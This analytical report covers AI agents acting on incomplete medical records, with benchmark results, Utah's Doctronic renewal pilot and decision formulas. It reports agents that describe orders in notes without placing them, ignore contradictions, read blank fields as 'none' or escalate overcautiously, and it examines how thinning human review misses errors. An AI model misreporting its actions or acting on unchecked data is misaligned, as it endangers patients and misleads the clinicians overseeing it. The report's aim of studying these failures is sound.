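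About 2% of the scenarios contain a contradiction, such as a child with a disease that effectively occurs only in older adults. The contradictions arose because the researchers drew each patient's characteristics independently, and they were kept to see whether agents would point them out. The weaker agents tended to carry on as if the data made sense. GPT-OSS-120B's average safety score was 2.67 in these scenarios and 3.35 in simple ones. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only about two dozen contradictory scenarios.

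### How the benchmark treats an empty field

The safety criteria in PatientAgentBench address the closed-world problem by calling for the agent to treat an empty field as possibly incomplete, and to ask whether the patient has any allergies instead of stating that there are none. But this appears in the description of the top score, 5, and asking about missing allergy information appears under 4. A score of 3 requires the agent to do no harm, recognize obvious dangers and refer only to facts in the record.

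An agent could therefore read a blank allergy list as "no allergies" and still pass, as long as this caused no harm in that conversation. So the best models' pass rates of 98% and 99% don't show that they handle blanks properly. The average scores are somewhat more informative. Opus 4.8 had the highest average safety score, 4.18, which suggests that it usually did more than the minimum. But each score covers many criteria, so it doesn't show how often the model asked about an empty field.

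Vatanparvar and colleagues also added clinical screening and safety rules to the agent's instructions. This raised the overall score by 0.21 points and brought pass rates close to 99% in all six areas without any change to the model. However, they used the benchmark's own findings to write the rules, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### Real patients' records, and the ones that tests leave out

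Invented records tend to be tidier than real ones. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists at Stanford, and uses the patients' de-identified and slightly altered records. A task might require the agent to find test results from several visits, work out a treatment, place the orders and write a note. Tasks took 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, completing 32%.

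On average, about half of the failed steps were failures of clinical reasoning, and 12% were failures to retrieve the necessary data. Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking a proton-pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record documented pantoprazole, which is one. The agent may not have opened the entry, or it may have retrieved it and failed to use it. GPT-5.5 made noticeably more tool calls on the tasks where it outperformed Opus, which suggests that failing to look up data was part of the problem. But making more calls was not enough by itself, since Kimi-K2.6 made about as many as GPT-5.5 and completed only 17% of the tasks.

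The most common failure in carrying out actions was for the agent to describe the right order in its note but never place it. This creates a new error in the record, because the next doctor or agent to read the note may assume the patient is already receiving the treatment.

Even tests based on real records leave some patients out. Physicians reviewed every PhysicianBench task to make sure that the clinical data it referred to matched the record. PhysAssistBench filters out sparse records. Graders need a correct answer to compare with, and a nearly empty chart may not support one. But filtering out these records removes the patients for whom an agent most needs to notice that something is missing, such as people who are new to a clinic or get most of their care elsewhere.

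Suppose an agent handles 90% of full records correctly but only 50% of sparse ones, and 30% of a clinic's patients have sparse records. A test without sparse records would give it 90%, while at the clinic it would be right for

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

of patients. The filtered test would also fail to show what the agent does with the rest. It might send every patient with a thin chart to a doctor, which is safe but slow, or it might treat the blanks as good news.

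A tester could avoid the grading problem by pairing cases as AgentAbstain does. The tester would take a full record for which the right decision is known, delete one fact that the decision depends on, and check whether the agent acts on the full record and asks about the incomplete one. This test would still be easier than many real cases, because the record of a patient who gets most care elsewhere usually has many gaps at once, and the agent would have to work out which of them matter.

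## Utah's prescription-renewal agent and the records it cannot see

Since January 2026, an AI agent run by the company Doctronic has been handling prescription renewals for real patients in a Utah pilot, with little of the information in a full chart. The agent can see which medicines pharmacies have supplied to a patient, and it asks the patient questions, but it doesn't need access to the chart kept by the patient's doctor.

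State law normally reserves this work for licensed prescribers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency that can relax rules for companies testing AI products, relaxed them for Doctronic in October 2025. The terms are in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which all the parties signed despite the word "draft" in the title. The agreement includes the company's safety plan and the list of drugs the agent may renew.

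### From a photographed label to a renewal

Under the agreement, a renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside service confirms her identity.
2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The software looks up her latest prescriptions through Surescripts, the network that also carries cancellation messages between clinics and pharmacies.
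4. The agent asks what she takes the drug for, how well it works, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. If the agent judges that a renewal fits clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. In the pilot's first phase, a physician has to approve it before it goes out.

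The agent can renew prescriptions but can't start a new drug or change a dose. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports an estimate from Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz that the agent's database connects to about 95% of pharmacies. The agent may therefore miss a medicine dispensed by a pharmacy that isn't connected.

The list had 192 entries when the parties signed. They range from vitamin E to the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and include lisinopril and amlodipine. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids.

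Suppose the lisinopril patient had used this service on 12 March. Her old bottle is labeled with her name and "lisinopril 10 mg". Surescripts would probably show the amlodipine from the hospital pharmacy, but many people take both drugs, so the new entry wouldn't look like a contradiction. The cardiologist's decision to stop lisinopril isn't in the dispensing record. Her best protection is the interview, because the agent asks about allergies and recent illnesses, and she knows that her tongue swelled nine days ago. The Utah design would probably do better here than the clinic's agent, which didn't ask her any questions.

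### When a physician gets involved

The agent must pass a case to a Utah-licensed physician if Surescripts shows a more recent prescription, such as one with a different dose. It must also do so if it detects conflicting information, if the case is too complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one.

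Most of these triggers depend on information available to the agent. If a hospital's laboratory system shows that a patient's kidneys are failing but nobody has told her, the agent cannot detect the problem. The guideline trigger can help, because a guideline may call for a recent test. The agent escalated some requests because the patient needed new laboratory work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

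If the software can't read the label or match the name, the agent tells the patient that it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support instead of referring her to a physician. A patient with two tablets left and a smudged label would have to find another way to renew her prescription.

Physicians also review the agent's decisions, in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review |
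|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | A physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | A physician reviews each decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |

From phase two on, a reviewer may find a mistake only after the patient has started taking the tablets. In phase three, reviewers will never look at most of the mistakes. If the agent issues 1,000 renewals a month and 10 are visibly wrong, the monthly sample will include, on average, 0.5 to 1 of those 10.

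The agreement also exempts the agent from a telehealth provider's duty to create medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic logs the agent's decisions so reviewers can trace them. But a patient's own doctor may never learn what the patient told the agent about side effects, so the pilot could leave new gaps in the records other providers keep.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

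On 6 May 2026 the state office published *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record. It lists six kinds of information that a Surescripts record doesn't reliably contain. The agent's interview could recover some of them:

| Missing information | Why it can matter | Could the patient supply it? |
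|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | Poor kidney function can make metformin, a diabetes drug, unsafe | Rarely the numbers |
| Vital signs | A blood-pressure drug may now be lowering the pressure too far | If she measures it at home |
| New diagnoses | Some drugs are dangerous in pregnancy, and bipolar disorder affects the choice of antidepressant | If she knows and mentions it |
| Reactions, even to a single dose | Another dose could be dangerous | Usually |
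| A recent decision to stop or change a drug | The old prescription may still look active | If she understood it |
| A doctor's concerns and plans | The doctor may want a test before the next renewal | Seldom |

A long gap between fills can suggest that a patient has stopped taking a drug. But if she stops taking it after a bad reaction to the first tablet in a bottle of 90, the log looks the same for three months as if she had taken one every day. A recent fill is also weak evidence that the doctor still wants her to take the drug, since pharmacies sometimes dispense drugs that doctors have stopped.

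### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April, it recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

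The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so they considered the pilot "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also objected that the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, should have come out of a public meeting. At the board's next meeting, on 21 May, the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

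The reply answers the concern that no doctor is involved, at least in phase one. It is less convincing on reassessment, because a doctor who reads the agent's file can reassess the patient only as far as the file allows. At the May meeting, the board's chair, Alan Smith, warned that an AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it receives, and that patients may leave out part of their history, intentionally or not. Doctors have the same problem on the telephone, but they can check some of the answers if they have the patient's chart.

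Two outside groups raised concerns about the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote that a renewal decision may require laboratory monitoring and knowledge of the patient's other illnesses, and objected to any AI system approving renewals without a physician's review at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the suspension, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

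### The state's case for encouraging record access

The state answers more fully in the May memorandum. It first accepts that a full health record allows a better-supported decision when the question depends on recent changes in test results or examination findings.

Its next premise is that prescribers often work without such a record. By 2021, 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified record systems, but these often don't exchange data well. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or the patient's word. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through renewal requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually don't have. Most states also let pharmacists give emergency refills when they can't reach the prescriber. Utah's rule allows a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed,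 if the patient is using the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. A strict record requirement would therefore hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

These comparisons show that renewals based on partial records are common, but not that they are safe. For emergency departments, the memorandum cites the Spanish study of prescription discrepancies mentioned earlier, which is evidence that accuracy suffers. It also acknowledges that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers the patient until the prescriber is available, whereas Doctronic's renewal takes the prescriber's place, though patients can get only a limited number of these renewals before they need to see a clinician.

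The office concedes that the comparison with other settings "is not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist can talk to her face to face and may remember her. A text conversation with an agent doesn't directly reproduce either. The office adds that missing information matters most in the care of long-term illness, which is the kind of care the pilot handles.

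Four other considerations are supposed to reduce the remaining risk: the restricted drug list, the phased review, the harm done when people don't take their medicines, and the benefits the pilot might demonstrate. On the harm from untaken medicines, the memorandum cites estimates of about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. Those figures cover every reason for not taking a drug, including forgetting. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. His figure includes patients who can't afford the medicine, so faster renewals would help with only part of that 30%.

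The pilot hadn't demonstrated the benefits either. After about three months, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, described the evidence of benefit as anecdotal because most measurements were scheduled for later phases.

The memorandum offers three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| A: require access | Retrieve her record from another provider, or give her a free telehealth appointment and start a record | No AI renewal |
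| B: encourage access | Recommend retrieval or a free appointment on her first or second visit | Record her reason and continue |
| C: no change | Nothing new | No reason recorded |

The office recommends B. It argues that A would restrict access while adding little safety, because the drug list already excludes the riskiest renewals. It also argues that patients under B would be about as well protected as those who use other channels, and that the pilot would produce useful data.

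The argument about access is weaker than it looks. According to the memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them may have no record to retrieve. Option A would offer them a free appointment instead, so it would shut out only patients who declined both routes or couldn't use either. An appointment wouldn't recover an old test result, but the clinician could order a new test.

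The claim that other channels are comparable also conflicts with the office's concession that those channels have information the agent lacks. Option B would produce data on why patients decline, but the reason wouldn't affect the renewal. Option B would treat a patient who has no other doctor the same as one who doesn't want to share her hospital chart, even though only the second has a chart that could contain a reason to stop the drug.

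### Listed drugs that need laboratory tests

The case for option B depends heavily on the drug list. According to the memorandum, the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, so the medicines "for which a comprehensive EHR would matter most" are already gone (an EHR is an electronic health record). But the final part of the same memorandum proposes these conditions for drugs that are on the list:

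| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Current laboratory values on file before release, questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit with a kidney check at about day 90, then physician review twice a year |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | A blood test of salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |
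| Long-term prednisone | A physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | Removal from the list |

These conditions contradict the claim that the list has removed the risk. If a clot-preventing drug can't be released without current laboratory values, it requires laboratory monitoring, and the agent needs a record that Surescripts doesn't supply. For these drugs, the office's conditions come close to option A. A patient could decline to share her chart, but someone would still have to provide her test results before she got apixaban.

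The 78-year-old woman in the earlier rivaroxaban example shows why the tests matter. Her kidneys now work less well, so her old dose of 20 mg is too high, but her pill bottle, the pharmacy's log and her own account all give that dose. Only a new kidney test would reveal the overdose, because she has no symptoms for the agent's questions to pick up.

The proposed conditions also leave out similar drugs. Hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide, torsemide and spironolactone are diuretics on the list that can upset the balance of salts in the blood, but the conditions require a test for only one diuretic, chlorthalidone. Ticagrelor works much like clopidogrel and isn't mentioned. The memorandum's opening pages connect creatinine with metformin and liver tests with statins, and both are on the list. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test, is also on the list.

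The list reduces the risk by excluding many of the drugs that need the closest monitoring, including warfarin, lithium and amiodarone, which all require regular blood tests. Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch, and the company removed several drugs on their advice. But it still includes some drugs for which an old or missing test result could lead to harm.

The prednisone rule could itself cause harm if a patient who can't do without the drug, like the veteran described earlier, misses the day-60 visit and the agent simply refuses the renewal.

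### The first results, per 100 requests

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the renewal was safe. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overcautious.

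Each of these percentages has a different base, so counts per 100 requests are easier to compare:

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The agent recommended renewal and the first reviewer agreed | 66 |
| The agent recommended renewal and the first reviewer wanted more information | 6 |
| The agent escalated and the reviewer agreed | 19 |
| The agent escalated and the reviewer found this overcautious | 9 |

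A second physician reviewed the roughly six questioned renewals and found about four of them appropriate. With those included, at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of the recommended cases, the pilot's most favorable figure. But because only the questioned renewals got a second review, that review could only raise the approval rate. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as with one another. If so, a second physician might also have questioned about six of the 66 renewals that the first one approved.

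Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Under the agreement, phase one covers the first 250 patients, and the pilot was still in that phase in August, so the sample probably contained at most a few hundred requests. A sample of 200 requests would have included 144 recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be about 85% to 95%.

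The safety record has the same limitation. After about three months, the status page reported no serious incidents and rated the disagreements between the agent and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. If 200 patients had received renewals without a serious incident, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as about 1.5%. Incidents are also discovered only if someone connects the harm with the renewal, and a patient who faints because of low potassium may go to an emergency room where nobody has heard of Doctronic.

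### Why the reviewers share the agent's blind spot

According to Fierce Healthcare, the physicians judged each renewal by the information the agent had gathered. They could catch a missed interaction between two listed drugs, a poor reading of the patient's answers, or a missing test result. But they couldn't see a diagnosis that was in neither the file nor the patient's answers.

Let *X* stand for everything in the agent's file and *H* for a fact that is only in the patient's chart. If the reviewer sees nothing but *X*, then

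P(reviewer agrees | *X*, *H*) = P(reviewer agrees | *X*).

A fact that reviewers can't see doesn't affect whether they agree with the agent. Suppose the charts of 5 out of 100 patients contain a reason not to renew, and nothing in the files reviewers see hints at it. Reviewers who agree with 91% of the agent's recommendations will approve four or five of those renewals. If 20 charts contain such a reason, reviewers will approve about 18 of those renewals, and the overall agreement rate will still be 91%. The agreement rate therefore can't show how often the missing record would have changed the decision.

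The six questioned renewals in every 100 are more informative about records than the 66 approved ones, because in those six a doctor noticed that information was missing and wanted it. The second review didn't supply it, usually because the second physician decided it wasn't necessary. That decision may have been reasonable, but it leaves unknown what a laboratory test would have shown.

The reviewers' lack of access to the missing records also affects how the company corrects the agent. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers found it overcautious. Some of those nine escalations per 100 may have been needless. But if the agent escalated because it had no recent kidney test, and the reviewer found the patient's answers reassuring, tuning would remove a useful check based on the judgment of someone who hadn't seen a recent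 test either. The state has been more cautious. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, it welcomed overcaution in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

A better test would obtain the full charts for a random sample of renewals after the agent had decided. One physician would judge each case from the agent's file alone, and another from the file and the chart. A third could also judge from the file alone, to separate the effect of the chart from ordinary disagreement between doctors. If none of 60 charts contained a reason to change the decision, the true rate of such charts would probably be below 5%. Patients without a chart elsewhere would need a new examination or blood test instead.

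Option B could make such a study easier, because some patients would agree to share their charts. But those patients may differ from the ones who decline. Patients with a regular doctor have more to share, and a patient who knows that her doctor stopped a drug has a reason to refuse.

### What changed after the memorandum

The state has adopted at least some of the memorandum's proposals. Its slides for the Utah Medical Board include improved requirements for health records and continuity of care, a clearer process for certain drugs, updated liability terms and the removal of one drug. The slides appear to date from the meeting on 18 June, since the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day record an update on the same subjects. The removed drug was probably flecainide, the only one the memorandum names for removal. In August, Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs instead of 192. The slides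 don't show whether the new record requirements match option B, or whether the agent now needs a blood test on file before it renews chlorthalidone.

The slides also list an independent evaluation that had begun, and "third-party validation of reported data". Validation could confirm that Doctronic counted its cases correctly, but it would reveal the shared blind spot only if the evaluators also obtained patients' charts. The slides don't describe the method. The same question applies beyond Doctronic, because the state asked the board to help assess about 40 new pilot proposals.

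In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in phase one on 10 August, and by then the state and the board had set up a joint working group. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure could reflect a real reduction in oversight or a reporting error.

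There is little evidence from the autumn. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post of 12 October, repeats the 91% and 97% figures but has no results from the independent evaluation. It describes reduced oversight as still to come, which suggests that phase one may have continued into October. The agreement's initial 12-month term began when it was signed in October 2025, so it ended around 24 October 2026, after less than ten months of live operation. The state could extend it once, by up to a year, but these accounts don't establish whether it did.

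Utah's next prescribing pilot started the same month. An agent from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions rather than renewals, and patients don't need an in-person visit, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Doctronic's agreement requires full review for longer, through its first 1,250 patients. Nolla's agent can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a missing record could do, although a pregnancy the agent doesn't know about would still matter for some acne drugs. In another change, Nolla's 12-month trial begins when the service becomes available to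 customers, according to *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), so delays before launch won't shorten it.

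## When to act, refresh the record, ask or escalate

Utah's officials had to decide how much of a patient's record an agent needs before it renews a prescription. Designers face a similar choice for every stored fact an agent uses, because checking a fact takes time and money, while relying on an old value can cause harm. A simple formula can help them decide how old each kind of fact can get before the agent should check it again.

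### How old a fact can get before it needs checking

Suppose a fact changes at an average rate *r* and is equally likely to change on any day. If someone last confirmed it *t* days ago, the chance that it has changed since then is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

Let *L* be the loss from acting on the fact if it is stale, and *C* the cost of refreshing it, which means checking it against an up-to-date source. Refreshing is worthwhile when

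(1 − e^(−*rt*)) × *L* > *C*.

This happens once the fact is older than −ln(1 − *C*/*L*) ÷ *r*.

Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so a clinic doesn't have to put a price on harm. It has to judge how many checks it would make to prevent one wrong action. If the answer is 50, the ratio is 0.02. For a dose that changes once every 180 days on average, the maximum age is then about 3.6 days. For a fact that changes once every 3,650 days, or ten years, it is about 74 days. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them:

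| Cost of a check ÷ loss from a stale fact | One change per 180 days | One change per 3,650 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9 hours | 7 days |
| 0.02 | 3.6 days | 74 days |
| 0.2 | 40 days | 814 days |

An agent shouldn't check allergies less often than doses just because they change less often. Missing a new allergy can be far worse than missing a small dose change, so allergies belong in a higher row of the table. Patients usually ask for renewals weeks or months apart, so in practice a 3.6-day limit means the agent should confirm the dose at every renewal.

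A clinic could estimate *r* from its own records. If 200 patients had 400 dose changes in a year, *r* would be one change per 182.5 patient-days. The count leaves out changes that nobody recorded, so the true rate is higher and the maximum age should be lower.

The agent has to measure a fact's age from when someone last confirmed it. If it measured from the newest entry, its own lisinopril order of 12 March would make the drug look recently confirmed.

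The formula also assumes that a refresh will reveal any change. If it reveals only a share *d* of changes, the left side must be multiplied by *d*. For the lisinopril patient's swelling, *d* was zero in the clinic's own chart, so rereading the chart would have been useless however old the record was.

### Why a hospital discharge calls for an immediate refresh

The formula treats every day alike, but a patient's medicines often change several at a time. During one hospital stay, doctors may stop one drug, start another and change the dose of a third.

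Consider a medication list that someone confirmed two days ago. At one change per 180 days, the chance that it is out of date is 1.1%, which is below the 2% at which a refresh becomes worthwhile. Now suppose the patient left the hospital yesterday, and 40% of such stays lead to a change. If *q* is the chance that the event changed the fact, the chance that the list is out of date becomes

1 − (1 − *q*)e^(−*rt*) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.989 = 41%.

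The expected loss is now about 20 times the cost of a refresh. An event with *q* above 2% justifies a refresh even if someone confirmed the list an hour earlier, so the software should refresh the list when the event occurs, without waiting for the list to reach its maximum age. Other events that could trigger a refresh include an emergency visit, a prescription from a doctor the clinic doesn't know, and a request for more tablets long before the last supply should have run out.

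The agent has to refresh the record from the hospital or the patient, because the clinic's own list won't have changed yet. Doctors may keep adjusting doses for some weeks after a discharge. If the rate rises to one change per 30 days, the maximum age falls to about 15 hours.

### Comparing four actions, including the harm of delay

Refreshing is only one way to deal with doubt. The agent can also act on what it has, ask the patient or escalate. Each option has an expected cost:

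effort + harm from waiting + (chance of a problem × share of problems missed × loss).

The table applies this to the lisinopril request, again with invented numbers. A wrong renewal loses 1,000 points, and this renewal has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| Action | Effort | Harm from waiting | Problems missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew now | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Read the clinic's chart again | 1 | 0 | 95% | 48.5 |
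| Ask the patient | 2 | 1 | 20% | 13 |
| Send to a doctor's queue (two days) | 15 | 4 | 10% | 24 |

Asking the patient is the best choice here because they know about the swelling and can reply quickly. Escalation would catch slightly more problems, but it costs more and takes longer.

The ranking changes if the patient has run out of a drug that is dangerous to miss. If each day without it adds 100 penalty points, the two-day queue has an expected penalty of about 220, far worse than renewing at once. If the patient also can't answer reliably, as with the veteran who went without prednisone, asking achieves little. A call to the doctor on duty might then be best, even if it takes much more effort than a message. The instruction to "escalate" is therefore too vague, because a phone call and a place in a queue can have very different results.

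The agent can also combine these actions. It might ask the patient first, then escalate to the doctor with her answer, so that the doctor has less to find out.

The clinic should set these rules in ordinary software instead of leaving the choice to the model. In Yang and Wu's diagnosis experiment, even the two most similar models, Gemini and GPT, chose different first actions in a third of the cases.

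### Chow's rule and selective prediction

The refresh rule has the same form as a much older rule for programs that classify things. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes when such a program should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*. If the program's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The program should therefore answer only if

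*p* > 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the program answers only if the probability that it is correct is above 80%. It would therefore answer at either 88% or 96%. In the refresh rule, the probability that a fact is still correct is e^(−*rt*), and the agent may use the fact only while this is above 1 − *C*/*L*, which is 98% in the example for that rule.

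Selective prediction means answering only above a threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines the two measures of how well it works. Coverage is the share of cases the program accepts, and risk is its average loss on those cases.

A hypothetical agent receives 1,000 renewal requests, of which 50 are unsafe. If it renews them all, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 5%. If it renews only requests that pass a threshold, it might renew 700, of which 7 are unsafe. Coverage falls to 70% and risk to 1%. Of the 300 requests it withholds, 43 are unsafe and 257 are safe, which makes those 257 over-escalations. Utah's agent had similar coverage, recommending renewal in 72% of cases, but nobody can calculate its risk without the missing charts.

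An agent can lower its error rate by accepting fewer cases, so a low error rate alone means little. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing programs by plotting accuracy against the share of cases they reject. It also notes that the test data should contain examples of the problems the program is supposed to reject, which for a renewal agent include outdated and incomplete records.

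### Why confidence can't reveal a bad record

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is right. An agent usually has only the probability given that its record is correct.

Suppose the model is 99% confident that a renewal is safe, which would be right if the chart were current. There is a 10% chance that the chart is stale, and only half of renewals based on stale charts are safe. The true probability is

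0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 94%.

With a threshold of 98%, the agent renews when it should check. The model's confidence may be reasonable given the chart it read, so better reasoning about the same chart wouldn't help.

Standard ways of finding doubtful cases may also miss this problem. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the available data don't settle the answer, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. The lisinopril chart seems to be neither, because it has a clear answer and looks like thousands of ordinary charts of people who take lisinopril.

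Designers can partly allow for unreliable probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A clinic could similarly require more certainty before acting on records of drugs that other doctors often change. But it would need to know which records are unreliable and by how much.

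A related idea is to let the model look things up only when it is unsure. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 medical questions. The study scored the model's confidence by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

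| Questions | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

The model's confidence helped identify wrong answers on the easier questions, where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist questions, retrieval helped a lot, but confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. In a smaller test on 200 of these questions, asking the model five more times barely helped identify wrong answers (AUROC 0.52), because it tended to repeat the same mistake.

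A model that gets only 15% of ten-choice questions right is close to guessing, so it's not surprising that its confidence was useless. But confidence was also a poor guide to correctness in five much larger models, which answered 31% to 58% of a sample of the specialist questions correctly (their AUROCs were 0.41 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance). The researchers conclude that always retrieving is safer when nobody has tested the model's confidence on the kind of question at hand. The case for retrieving is stronger for a patient's medicines, because the model never learned them in training.

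*Sufficient Context* combines the model's confidence with a separate judgment of whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer. Its automatic judge was 93% accurate. This method could catch a chart with no kidney result, but an outdated chart that still lists lisinopril as active could pass because it does contain an answer about what the patient takes. An agent therefore also needs to check where each fact came from and how old it is.

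### A check just before the action

Before an agent sends a prescription, the software can run through six items:

| Item | What to establish | What to do if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts | Each fact the decision needs has a value or an explicit "none" | Find a source that would have it, or ask |
| Source | Who recorded the fact, and whether this is the original or a copy | Query the original |
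| Age | When someone last confirmed it, and what has happened since | Refresh |
| Data link | The connection works, has no known faults and covers the whole period | Open the other system directly |
| Conflicts | The entries agree with one another and with the request | Ask or escalate |
| Reversibility | Someone could undo the action before it does harm | Require stronger evidence, or take a smaller step |

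The model shouldn't be able to skip this check, because even the best agent in AgentAbstain handled only 59.5% of the paired tasks correctly. For that benchmark, Liu and colleagues sorted the 541 tools in their test environments into 246 that look something up, 119 that verify a condition and 176 that change something. A clinic could enforce the check by sorting its own tools the same way and blocking every tool that changes something until the check has passed.

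A renewal agent should also check the record just before it sends the order, because a connection may fail or a new entry may arrive while it is working. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in Scout, a system that Duke University's hospitals use to search patients' records. Scout checked once that it had evidence for its answer, after it had finished retrieving records. In rare cases the retrieval failed midway, and Scout could then have answered without evidence. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer.

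Scout also shows why the check should include the period searched. Between May and July 2026, its developers replaced the "all time" option with a two-year window, mainly to save money. The median search of the whole record cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand, but an agent that searched only the two-year window and found no allergic reaction could not rule out one three years ago.

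The table below applies the check to the lisinopril request and to the veteran from Spokane who takes warfarin. For the veteran, suppose an agent places the Arizona doctor's antibiotic order.

| Item | Lisinopril renewal | Antibiotic for the veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts | **Reactions unknown, because the allergy list is blank** | Current medicines are listed |
| Source | The clinic's own chart, which doesn't cover hospital care | **A copy in VA's repository** |
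| Age | **Nobody has confirmed the list since October at the latest** | Recent |
| Data link | **None to the hospital** | **Patient has used a site with the new system** |
| Conflicts | **Tablets running low in March, but supply should last until May** | **Two prescriptions with the same drug number** |
| Reversibility | She may take a tablet the day she collects it | He may start the antibiotic the same day |

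The lisinopril request has four problems (in bold), any one of which would have been enough to stop an automatic renewal. By the formula, a five-month-old list has a 57% chance of being out of date at one change per 180 days. The agent should ask the patient for the name on the box and whether she has had any reactions. Her answers would show that she needs amlodipine, which the clinic has never prescribed, so the request should go to a doctor.

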